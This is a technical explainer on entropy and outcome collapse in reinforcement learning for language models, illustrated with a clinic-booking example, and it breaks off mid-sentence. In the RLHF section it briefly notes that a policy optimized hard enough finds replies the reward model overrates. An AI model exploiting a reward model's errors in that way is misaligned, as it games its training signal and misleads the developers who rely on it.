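# Trained stochasticity and entropy collapse in policy optimization

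## What is a mixed policy, and what is entropy collapse?

Reinforcement learning scores what a system tries and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action or output in each situation. Some policies do nearly the same thing every time a situation comes up. A mixed policy gives substantial probability to more than one action or output in the same situation.

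Suppose a language model books appointments for a clinic open on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Either day suits any one patient, and the developers have trained the model to offer each day half the time so that the two days fill evenly. After further training, perhaps on an unrelated task, the model offers Tuesday 99% of the time. Each reply is still good on its own, so neither a patient nor a grader who scores replies one at a time would notice the change. To detect it, someone would have to send the same request a few dozen times and count how often the model offers each day.

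A loss of variety like this one is usually called entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a substantial fall in a model's entropy during training, to a markedly low level. In one run logged in *What Broke & Why* (2026), entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. These numbers measure the model's uncertainty about its next token (a word or piece of a word). The clinic instead lost variety in the outcome, which is better called outcome collapse, where probability concentrates on one or a few outcomes although others are as good or nearly as good. The two kinds of collapse often occur together, but either can happen alone.

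### From logits to probabilities

A neural network does not produce probabilities directly. It computes a number for each option, the option's logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), with the sum running over all options b.

A softmax policy's probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. With two options, equal logits give an even split, a gap of 2.2 gives 90/10, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99/1. No finite gap gives 100/0, so every option keeps some probability, but it can be so small that training never samples the option.

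The reward r(a) is the score for an outcome, and the standard objective is the expected reward, J = Σ π(a) r(a). Policy-gradient methods raise J by sampling from the policy and adjusting the network after each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the direction to move in:

gradient ≈ average over samples of (advantage of a) × ∇ log π(a).

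The advantage is how much better the sampled action did than expected, and ∇ log π(a) is the change in the network that would make that action more likely. A positive advantage therefore raises the action's probability, and a negative one lowers it. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* that, for a softmax policy, the sampled action's logit moves by the advantage times one minus its probability. Every other action's logit moves the opposite way, by the advantage times its own probability. Suppose the clinic's model is at 50/50, samples Tuesday, and receives an advantage of 1, with a learning rate of 0.1. Tuesday's logit goes up by 0.05, Thursday's goes down by 0.05, and the split becomes roughly 52.5/47.5.

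### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a policy, in bits, is

H(π) = − Σ π(a) log₂ π(a).

It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and for two outcomes it peaks at one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. The companion quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy π has moved from another policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log₂ ( π(a) / π₀(a) ).

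| Split | Logit gap | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence from 50/50 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 99/1 | 4.60 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which puts the even split at 0.69 "nats" rather than one bit.

Training often includes a KL penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, that grows as the policy diverges from a fixed earlier policy, called the reference policy. KL divergence is not symmetric. Moving from a 50/50 reference to 99/1 gives a divergence of 0.92 bits, but moving from a 99/1 reference back to 50/50 gives 2.33 bits. If a policy collapses and then becomes the reference, restoring the mixture is therefore penalized more than losing it was.

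### RLHF, RLVR, PPO and GRPO

Four abbreviations are common in work on language models. RLHF and RLVR differ in the source of their reward, and PPO and GRPO are methods for turning rewards into updates.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) established the standard version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a model on human-written demonstrations. People then rank four to nine of its replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, with a per-token KL penalty to keep it close to the model from the first step. The penalty is needed because a policy optimized hard enough will find replies that the reward model overrates.

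Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, compares the final number in a mathematical solution with the known result and gives a fixed reward if they match and nothing otherwise. *Tulu 3* kept the KL penalty, but later work on reasoning often drops it. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), for example, drops it on the grounds that its effect is often negligible or counterproductive. Without the penalty, only the reward remains, and it is the same for every correct answer.

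Schulman and colleagues' proximal policy optimization (PPO) reuses each batch of samples for several updates. To keep the policy from changing too much, it tracks the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio leaves a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, the objective stops rewarding further movement in that direction. On one batch, it therefore rewards raising a token's probability from 50% to at most 60%, or from 1% to at most 1.2%. PPO also trains a separate network to estimate the expected reward, which it needs to compute advantages.

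GRPO, group relative policy optimization, does without that network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) instead samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the original set-up, and scores each against the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If six of eight answers are correct and each correct answer earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.75. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero. The same is true of the clinic's model when both days earn full reward, so four Tuesdays and four Thursdays produce the same eight zeros as eight Tuesdays. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative variant in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference policy. If the policy has lost its mixture by then, the asymmetry of the KL penalty works against restoring it.

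### Token entropy and outcome entropy

A language model writes one token at a time and has a fresh probability distribution at each position. Token entropy is the average of the entropies of those distributions. In the notation of Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, for a text of T tokens,

H(token) = (1/T) Σ H( π(· | text so far) ).

Outcome entropy also depends on what counts as an outcome. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) defines the outcome as a function of the whole trajectory, so many different texts can map to one outcome. The probability of an outcome is the total probability of the texts that lead to it, and outcome entropy is the entropy of the distribution over outcomes.

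Suppose the clinic's model writes a twenty-word reply, choosing each word with equal probability from two interchangeable options. Token entropy is one bit at each position, and there are over a million possible replies. If every reply offers Tuesday, outcome entropy is zero.

Suppose instead that the reply is a hundred tokens long, with ninety-nine fixed and one that is "Tuesday" or "Thursday" with equal probability. Average token entropy is 0.01 bits, which on most training dashboards would look like a model that had already collapsed. Outcome entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. If the uncertain token drifts to 99/1, the mixture nearly disappears and outcome entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.08, but average token entropy falls only from 0.01 to 0.0008, a change too small to see on the usual curve.

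The entropy of the complete text equals the entropy of the outcome plus the average entropy of the text given the outcome. The synonym model has 0 bits of outcome entropy and 20 bits of remaining text entropy, while the one-token model has 1 bit and 0 bits. Training could lower one part and raise the other by the same amount without changing the total.

Real models seem to have some of both. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that most tokens in Qwen3-8B's mathematical solutions have low entropy, and that the high-entropy minority often act as forks where the reasoning can branch. Wording also varies freely. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the three strings, but only 0.33 over the two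 meanings, which have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The paper's method is to sample several answers and merge those that a second model judges to imply each other. These judgments matched hand labels about 93% of the time on one set of trivia questions. That error rate is tolerable for short answers, but someone still has to decide which differences count.

Jin and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between token entropy and the diversity of a model's responses during training, but *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) shows that entropy can be misleading. The paper compares GRPO with self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the predictions it makes after seeing a correct answer. On science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but gained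 less from repeated tries. With Qwen3-8B, self-distillation did slightly better on a single try, but its average pass@16 (the probability that at least one of sixteen sampled answers is correct) was 78.7%, against 83.6% for GRPO. On a separate path-finding task, token entropy did not distinguish plain GRPO from a version with a diversity reward, even though that version explored visibly more routes.

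These results are compatible because Jin and colleagues worked with one base model and variants of GRPO, whereas Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared different training methods. Token entropy is probably a fair gauge within one training recipe but a poor one across recipes. Neither study tracked a chosen split between two named outcomes, which requires sampling many replies and counting the outcomes. Higher entropy is also not automatically better. Fu and colleagues point out that even the entropy of complete texts includes right and wrong answers alike, and there are many more possible wrong answers than right ones.

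### Why a policy might be random

In most of the literature on entropy collapse, randomness matters as a means of exploration. If a policy always takes the same action, training never reveals the rewards for the others, so Schulman and colleagues allow for an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability across actions, "to ensure sufficient exploration". Chen and colleagues recommend high entropy early in training and a gradual reduction later, for the sake of performance and stable output. On this view, a nearly deterministic final policy may not be a problem, provided its entropy fell late enough in training.

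A policy can also remain random because its training objective doesn't favor one correct answer over another. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that the RLVR objective reaches its maximum at any policy that puts all its probability on correct answers. A policy that always gives the same correct answer scores 1, and so does one that spreads its probability over all the correct answers, evenly or not. If a model trained this way still varies its answers, the variation is left over from its starting policy and chance in sampling.

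Sometimes people want the mixture itself, as the clinic does. So does a chemist who uses a model to propose molecules and needs a range of good candidates, one of the applications Sinha and colleagues have in mind. Lochab and colleagues argue that an even spread is also more robust. If some correct outputs later stop working, and nobody knows in advance which, an even spread keeps the most probability on the ones that still work in the worst case. If the clinic closes on Tuesdays, a 50/50 policy still offers an open day half the time, while a 99/1 policy that favors Tuesday does so 1% of the time. Researchers have also trained agents to choose at random between shorter and longer trajectories, using a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) that is smaller when an agent repeats a length.

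A remedy for entropy collapse that was designed to help exploration may not preserve a mixture that someone wants to keep. It may keep entropy high for a thousand steps and then let it fall, or it may keep the wording varied while the answer converges on Tuesday.

### Penalized, tolerated or restored

Whether a deliberately trained mixture would survive continued optimization, later fine-tuning and greater capability depends first on how the training objective affects it. Let p be the probability that the clinic's model offers Tuesday.

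The objective can penalize the mixture. If Tuesday gets a reward of 1 and Thursday gets 0.9, the expected reward is 0.9 + 0.1p, where p is the probability of choosing Tuesday. It is 0.95 for an even split and rises steadily to 1 as p approaches 1. A reward model that scores one phrasing slightly higher than another would be enough to cause this, even if nobody intended it.

If both days earn 1, expected reward is 1 whatever p is. The even split is optimal, but so is every other split, so when chance moves the policy off 50/50, nothing in the reward brings it back. Where it ends up then depends on the optimization dynamics, according to Lochab and colleagues.

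Training can instead restore the mixture by rewarding an outcome less as it becomes more frequent. Sinha and colleagues do this by dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability. With equal rewards of 1, both days have an adjusted reward of 2 at an even split. At 99/1, the adjusted reward is 1.01 for Tuesday and 100 for Thursday, so the next updates push hard toward Thursday until the balance returns. With rewards of 1 and 0.9, the split settles at about 53/47 rather than 100/0, so a small difference in reward no longer eliminates one of the outcomes. Entropy bonuses and KL penalties also counter concentration, but the split they push toward may not be the one the developers chose.

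Whether training restores, tolerates, or penalizes a mixture depends on the current objective. If one reward restored a mixture, a later round of training may still use a reward that merely tolerates it, or one that penalizes it, and the earlier training will not protect the mixture then.

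## When does an objective call for randomizing?

The clinic's even split is the best policy only if the objective is higher at 50/50 than at both extremes. Expected reward cannot meet this condition because it is linear in p, the probability of offering Tuesday, so it is either constant or highest at p = 0 or p = 1.

### Why a fixed reward never requires a mixture

The same is true of decisions that take many steps. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action, and these two alone determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Such a reward is called a Markov reward. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay.

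The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* proves that some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, even among policies that randomize or use the whole history. The future depends on the past only through the current state, so each state has a best achievable value. The value of an action in that state is its immediate reward plus the discounted best value of whatever state comes next. A policy that randomizes earns a weighted average of these action values, which can't exceed the largest. Taking the action with the largest value in every state is therefore optimal, however ties are broken.

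One of the textbook's examples is a conversational agent whose state is the transcript so far. A language model fits this description, with the next token as its action. So for any fixed reward on finished replies, each prompt has a single best reply, or several that tie.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe exactly which sets of policies can be optimal. Each state has a set of optimal actions, and a policy is optimal if and only if it takes only actions from those sets. Any optimal mixture therefore ties with every other mixture of the same actions, as it does at the clinic when both days earn 1. Their example is rock-paper-scissors, where no Markov reward makes "play each with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

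A fixed Markov reward can therefore penalize a mixture or leave it unpenalized, but it can't restore one. A mixture avoids the penalty only if its options tie exactly. Such ties are probably rare under a learned reward model, because its scores are continuous, but they are common in RLVR.

### Behaviour that no Markov reward can express

Markov rewards also fail to express some tasks that involve no randomness. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked when a reward can make every policy in a set of acceptable deterministic policies optimal and all other policies worse. One of their counterexamples is the instruction "always move the same direction" on a grid. A reward that makes all four of the acceptable policies optimal also makes every direction optimal in every cell, so an agent that keeps changing direction does just as well.

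The clinic could have this problem too. Suppose the model books appointments for two siblings separately, without access to the first booking when it makes the second. Their parents want both appointments on the same day but don't care which day. If each booking earns its own reward, the combined total for Tuesday–Tuesday and Thursday–Thursday is the sum of the same four numbers as the combined total for Tuesday–Thursday and Thursday–Tuesday. The two same-day plans therefore can't both score higher than the two split plans.

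These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Miura (2023) later showed in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that several reward functions used together can characterize any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

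A mixture can be strictly better only if the set-up differs from the one the theorem assumes. The theorem does not cover Sinha and colleagues' adjusted reward, because that reward depends on the policy's own probabilities as well as on the state and action. A mixture can also be strictly better when observation is limited, when there is a constraint or an opponent, or when the objective depends on the whole distribution.

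### An agent that cannot tell two states apart

In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) proposed searching among randomized policies when an agent can't observe the full state. Their smallest example has two states that look identical to the agent, and two actions, A and B. In one state, A moves the agent to the other state and B leaves it where it is. In the other state, the two actions swap effects. The reward is R for moving and −R for staying put.

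An agent that always chooses A moves at most once and then stays put forever. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the formulas that Singh and colleagues derive give these returns:

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Best policy with full observation | 10 |
| Alternating A and B, from the worse start | 8 |
| Choosing A or B at random, 50/50 | 0 |
| Best deterministic policy without memory | −8 |

Randomizing is far better than any fixed choice. The linear argument fails here because the agent has to use the same probability in both states, and that probability also determines how long it spends in each. If it chooses A with probability p, its long-run average reward is −(2p − 1)², which is 0 at an even split, −0.64 at 90/10 and −0.96 at 99/1. An agent that leans toward A spends most of its time stuck in the state where A does nothing, so the reward pushes p back toward one half even without an added diversity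 term.

Hidden information gives an agent a reason to randomize only when the agent acts repeatedly on the same observation and its choices affect one another. If the clinic's model makes a single booking without knowing which day the patient prefers, expected reward is still linear in p, so randomizing has no advantage.

An agent that remembers its last action has no reason to randomize, because it can alternate and earn 8, whereas randomizing earns 0. DReST similarly relies on the agent not remembering its earlier trajectory lengths, since it could otherwise alternate between them.

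### A limit on average cost

Suppose acting has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, waiting has a reward and cost of 0, and the average cost may not exceed 0.3. Always acting breaks the limit, and always waiting earns nothing. Acting at random 30% of the time earns an average of 0.3, the most the limit allows. Among policies without memory, this mixture is the only optimal policy.

Problems of this kind are called constrained MDPs. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains their theory and credits a book by Eitan Altman with the result that optimal policies may need to randomize. Restricting the choice to deterministic policies can reduce the achievable value by as much as the gap between the best policy and the worst.

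The best mixture of actions can also depend on how often each situation comes up. In the post's example, an agent starts on the left or on the right. From the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn 1 on the main reward but −1 on a second reward, whose average must not fall below zero. Starting on the right earns 1 on both. The constraint therefore lets the agent move in at most a quarter of left starts when these make up 80% of all starts, and in at most two thirds when they make up 60%. A policy trained for the first population would move too rarely in the second, even though the actions and rewards in each state are the same.

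Replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty λ on cost, so that acting earns 1 − λ, doesn't single out the right mixture. At λ = 0.9 the best policy is always to act, and at λ = 1.1 it is never to act. At the correct value, λ = 1, both choices earn 0 and every mixture is optimal. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the argument for a fixed penalty "seriously flawed" for this reason. λ has to keep changing, rising when the policy goes over the cost limit and falling when it stays under.

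The outcome depends on whether the policy or the constraint's Lagrange multiplier adjusts faster. The post simulated both cases on a problem with one state and two actions, where the solution was an even split between the actions. When the multiplier adjusted faster, the policy settled at one half, though slowly and with oscillations. When the policy adjusted faster, it kept swinging between its two deterministic extremes. According to the post, almost every paper that used two speeds to learn under constraints had made the policy adjust faster.

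A constraint could keep the clinic's offers split between Tuesday and Thursday. If Tuesday earns 1, Thursday earns 0.9, and at most half the offers may be for Tuesday, the unique optimum is a 50/50 split. The constraint's Lagrange multiplier is 0.1, and a fixed penalty of that size on Tuesday offers makes the two days exactly equal in value. If later training drops both the constraint and the penalty, Tuesday is again worth 0.1 more than Thursday.

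However, constraints call for only a little randomness. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* proves that with K limits on long-run average cost, an optimal policy never needs to randomize in more than K states. With a single limit, a policy that alternates between actions in a fixed pattern is also optimal. In the example above, it could act on three steps out of every ten.

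### Objectives over the whole distribution

A policy's visit distribution is the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair. An ordinary return is linear in this distribution, because it equals the sum of each pair's share times its reward, up to a constant factor. A more general objective can be any function of the visit distribution. If the function is concave, a blend of two distributions scores at least as well as the average of their scores, and often better. Maximizing such a function is called convex reinforcement learning, because it is equivalent to minimizing a convex function. Skalse and Abate mention it as one way to go beyond Markov rewards.

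Skalse and Abate also study several objectives that combine multiple rewards. One of them, MaxMin, scores a policy by its lowest total across the rewards. Suppose one reward counts Tuesday bookings and another counts Thursday bookings. Always offering Tuesday scores 0, a 90/10 split scores 0.1 and an even split scores 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce an objective that combines rewards only if the objective is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum of them. MaxMin is not equivalent to such a sum, except in the trivial case where one reward is always the lowest.

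Suppose the clinic instead uses a smoother objective that gives each day's bookings diminishing returns, and scores the model by √p + √(1 − p). Always offering Tuesday scores 1, a 90/10 split scores 1.26 and an even split scores 1.41. At 90/10, increasing Tuesday's share adds value at a rate of 0.53, while increasing Thursday's share adds value at a rate of 1.58. Training therefore shifts probability toward Thursday until the two rates are equal at 50/50.

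The developers have to recalculate the rates as the policy changes. If they computed them once at 90/10 and used them as fixed rewards, the best policy would be to offer Thursday every time. If they computed them at 50/50 instead, the two days would tie, and mixing them would score no better than always offering the same day.

These objectives reward a frequency, and randomizing is only one way to produce it. A scheduler outside the model that alternated between the days would fill the clinic just as evenly, and it may well be more robust, because later training of the model could not disturb it. A language model that handles each request separately has to randomize because it has no record of which days it has already assigned.

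### Games and the need for an opponent

In a game, a predictable rotation is not good enough, because an opponent can learn it. Matching pennies is the simplest example. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the first shows heads with probability p and the second with probability q, the first player's expected winnings are

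(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

For any fixed q, this is again a straight line in p. If the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, the best reply is to show heads every time, for an average gain of 0.2. If the opponent plays 50/50, every strategy earns 0. Both players playing 50/50 is nevertheless the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing their own. If the first player moves to 60% heads, the second can switch to tails every time and win 0.2 per round.

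*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the same point with rock-paper-scissors and uses it to explain the changing Lagrange multiplier in a constrained problem, which acts as an opponent to the policy. The policy keeps mixing actions because the opponent can adapt. If the opponent is fixed at 50/50, the objective allows the mixture but doesn't favor it, and if the opponent is fixed at 60/40, further training removes the mixture.

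Nor does an adapting opponent guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium. Write x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, so that the even split is at x = y = 0 and the first player's winnings are xy. If both players follow their own gradients with a step size of 0.1, each round of training changes the two numbers as follows:

x → x + 0.1y  
y → y − 0.1x

The pair would circle the equilibrium forever if the steps were infinitely small, but with steps of this size it spirals slowly outward. If the first player starts at 60/40 and the second at 50/50, their distance from equilibrium grows from 0.20 to 0.33 in a hundred rounds, so each player then swings between roughly 66/34 and 34/66. Play averaged over a full cycle stays close to even, but training could stop with the policy almost anywhere on the loop.

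Language-model training can face the same difficulty. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained one model to insert errors into mathematical solutions and a second to detect them. They warn that standard gradient methods in such games can cycle, behave chaotically or diverge, so they gave both players KL penalties and entropy bonuses and used an optimizer that also uses past gradients. The detector raised the accuracy of the models it guided by 3.4 percentage points on average over the strongest comparison method. This is good evidence that the detector is useful, but weaker evidence that the game converged. In their proof, they infer convergence from the strong concavity of each player's regularized payoff in its own policy. That inference works in a zero-sum game, where the players' effects on each other cancel, but their game is not zero-sum.

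### How regularization makes the final policy settle

In matching pennies, a small penalty turns the outward spiral into an inward one. Suppose we subtract from each player's payoff 0.05 times the square of its x or y, a simple stand-in for a KL penalty toward an even reference policy. Each round then also shrinks x and y by 1%. From the same start, the distance from equilibrium falls from 0.20 to 0.12 in a hundred rounds, instead of growing to 0.33, and it keeps falling toward zero.

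If the reference policy isn't itself an equilibrium, the players settle away from the game's equilibrium. With both references at 90% heads and the same penalty, the first player settles at about 54% heads and the second at about 46%. The game mostly determines these mixtures, but the reference still distorts them.

DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 system for playing the board game Stratego, dealt with this by updating the reference. It trained under a penalty until play settled, made the settled policy the new reference, and repeated. In the matching-pennies example, a second round would bring both players within one percentage point of 50/50. But when two outcomes merely tie, each new reference preserves whatever drift has already happened.

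### Nash learning from human feedback

Human preferences can produce a game of this kind. A standard reward model gives each reply a single score, so if people prefer A to B and B to C, it has to rank A above C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that real preferences may instead form a cycle. Suppose the clinic also opens on Saturdays, and its patients fall into three equal groups:

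- Tuesday, then Thursday, then Saturday
- Thursday, then Saturday, then Tuesday
- Saturday, then Tuesday, then Thursday

Two thirds of patients prefer Tuesday to Thursday, two thirds prefer Thursday to Saturday, and two thirds prefer Saturday to Tuesday. No set of scores for the three days can reproduce all three majorities. Whichever day the model always offers, two thirds of patients would prefer a specific other day.

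*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the score with a model that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. Two policies compete to produce the preferred reply and are trained toward the equilibrium. In the example, the equilibrium is an even split among the three days, which wins exactly half its comparisons against any alternative. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) notes that an equilibrium policy wins at least 50% of the time against any other policy, which no deterministic policy in the example can do.

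*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the method's KL penalty makes each player's objective strictly curved where it was flat or straight, which leaves the game with a single equilibrium. In this quantal response equilibrium, players give better replies more probability but do not always play the best one. As in matching pennies, it need not coincide with the equilibrium of the original game.

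Training also has to end at the equilibrium, because reaching it only on average isn't practical. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* notes that using the average policy would mean storing and running every past version of a language model. Nash-MD, the algorithm in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, does converge in its final policy. It trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the initial policy, which keeps the opponent from moving too far. The guarantee covers tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every reply. For neural networks, the paper offers policy-gradient versions and tests them on text summarization.

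Later work has narrowed that gap. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyzes a more realistic way of representing policies and proves that under simple self-play, in which a policy trains against itself, the final policy converges with high probability. The paper also identifies a possible instability and addresses it with a proximal point method, which solves a sequence of games that each penalize movement away from the previous solution, much as DeepNash did. It then applies a practical version, Nash Prox, to language models.

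None of this would preserve the clinic's original mixture, because a preference cycle needs at least three options and the clinic offers only Tuesday and Thursday. If 55% of patients prefer Tuesday, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to offer Tuesday every time. If patients are split evenly, every policy is an equilibrium without the penalty. Adding the penalty then leaves only the reference policy, whatever its mix of the two days.

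## What mixture do entropy and KL penalties settle on?

When both days earn the same reward, the clinic's model has infinitely many best policies. Adding an entropy bonus or a KL penalty leaves it with exactly one. A short calculation gives that policy from the rewards, the reference policy and the strength of the penalty.

### The optimum with an entropy bonus

Suppose developers add α times the policy's entropy, measured in nats, to the expected reward. The objective becomes

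J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a).

Now define a second distribution, G(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(r(b)/α) over all options b. Rearranging gives r(a) = α log G(a) + α log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = α log Z − α KL(π ‖ G).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals G. The best policy is therefore G, which gives each option a probability proportional to exp(r/α). If Tuesday has a reward of 1 and Thursday has a reward of 0.9, G favors Tuesday by exp(0.1/α) to 1.

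The entropy bonus counteracts drift because it makes each option's effective reward r(a) − α log π(a), which grows as the option becomes rarer. If both days have a reward of 1, α is 0.1 and the policy has drifted to 90% Tuesday and 10% Thursday, the effective rewards are 1.01 for Tuesday and 1.23 for Thursday. However, the bonus pulls the policy toward G, regardless of the split the developers intended. G is even when the rewards are equal, but it is 88/12 when the rewards are 1 and 0.9 and α is 0.05.

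If the bonus covers the entropy of complete texts, a language model's mixture also depends on how many ways each answer can be worded. Suppose there are twenty ways to offer Tuesday and ten ways to offer Thursday, all with the same reward. The best policy spreads its probability evenly over the thirty texts, so it offers Tuesday two thirds of the time.

### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

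Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning applies the bonus at every step of a longer task. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) credits the entropy term to a 2008 paper by Brian Ziebart and colleagues. In each state, the best policy gives an action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Q is the expected sum of rewards and later entropy bonuses from that action onward, so an action that keeps more options open gets more probability even if it earns no more reward.

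Soft actor-critic, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018, is a widely used version for neural networks. Its critic network learns to estimate Q, and its actor network learns to match exp(Q/α). Many implementations also tune α automatically, raising it when the policy's entropy is below a target chosen by the developers and lowering it when the entropy is above, much like a Lagrange multiplier.

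A target entropy sets how random the policy is but not which options it favors. With a target of 0.47 bits, the clinic's model would settle on a 90/10 split favoring the day with the higher reward, whether the gap in reward were 0.1 or 0.001, because α would shrink along with the gap. An even split requires a target of one bit, which no finite α can reach if the rewards differ at all.

Eysenbach and Levine's main subject is robustness. They prove that, with α = 1, expected reward plus entropy equals the lowest expected reward an adversary can impose by choosing from a certain set of alternative reward functions after seeing the policy. In their example, two options have rewards of 2 and 1, and the adversary does best by changing each reward to r(a) − log π(a). A policy that always takes the first option then gets 2, and an even split gets 2.19. The best policy mixes them about 73/27 and gets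 2.31, with both options having the same adjusted reward. The adversary makes mixing optimal, as the opponent does in matching pennies.

Their second theorem covers changes in the environment. Training with the entropy bonus on a suitably pessimistic version of the reward maximizes a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of altered environments, and this set grows with the policy's entropy. In simulation, an agent trained this way learned many routes for pushing a puck to a goal and often got around an obstacle that appeared only at test time, while the standard agent almost always hit it. In a peg-insertion task, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded when an adversary moved the hole by 1.5 or 2 cm.

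These results give a reason to want some randomness, but not an even split in particular. The robust policy in the two-option example is 73/27, and a different reward gap would give a different policy. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that robustness required a fairly large entropy coefficient.

Developers could also choose the mixture first and derive the rewards from it. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) sets the reward of each action to log π\*(a), where π\* is a chosen policy, which makes π\* the maximum-entropy optimum. For a 70/30 split, Tuesday's reward would have to be 0.85 higher than Thursday's at α = 1. If developers kept those rewards in a later run but lowered α to 0.1, the odds would go from 7:3 to about 4,800:1.

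### The optimum with a KL penalty

A penalty of β times KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π_ref is the reference policy, leads to a similar result. The same substitution works with G(a) proportional to π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β), so the best odds between two outcomes are

(reference odds) × exp(reward gap / β).

If the rewards are equal, the second factor is 1 at every β. A 90/10 reference stays 90/10, and weakening the penalty does nothing to even it out. If Tuesday earns 0.1 more than Thursday, the optimum depends heavily on β:

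| β | Odds multiplied by | From a 50/50 reference | From a 90/10 reference | From a 10/90 reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5/47.5 | 91/9 | 11/89 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88/12 | 98.5/1.5 | 45/55 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.995/0.005 | 99.9995/0.0005 | 99.96/0.04 |

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as common. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, a reward gap of 0.1 at that β produces odds of more than 10⁴³ to 1 in favor of the higher-reward response. Keeping the split within 60/40 would require the two rewards to differ by no more than about 0.0004, a precision that a learned reward model seems unlikely to achieve.

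A KL penalty therefore pulls the policy back to a particular mixture, which depends on the reward gap, the reference and β. The mixture is 50/50 if the reference is even and the rewards tie, or if an uneven reference cancels the reward gap, as a 10/90 reference does here at β = 0.046. Sinha and colleagues similarly write that KL regularization merely opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning.

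GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding an entropy bonus to a KL penalty flattens the reference distribution. When rewards are equal and the entropy and KL coefficients match (α = β), the optimal policy's odds are the square root of the reference odds, so a 90/10 reference leads to a 75/25 policy.

The reference also has to stay fixed. If each round of training uses the previous optimum as its reference, each round multiplies the odds again. After twenty rounds at β = 1, an even split becomes 88/12, the same as after a single round at β = 0.05.

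### Why reversing the KL divergence is not enough

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL divergence, and KL(π_ref ‖ π) is the forward one. A flexible model can match the whole target distribution in either direction, so whether it covers several peaks depends on whether the target has them, and the penalty helps define that target. Many researchers instead expect the reverse direction to concentrate on one peak and the forward direction to cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) explain that this intuition comes from fitting models that are too simple for their target, such as a single bell curve for a distribution with two peaks.

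With a forward penalty, they find that the optimum is

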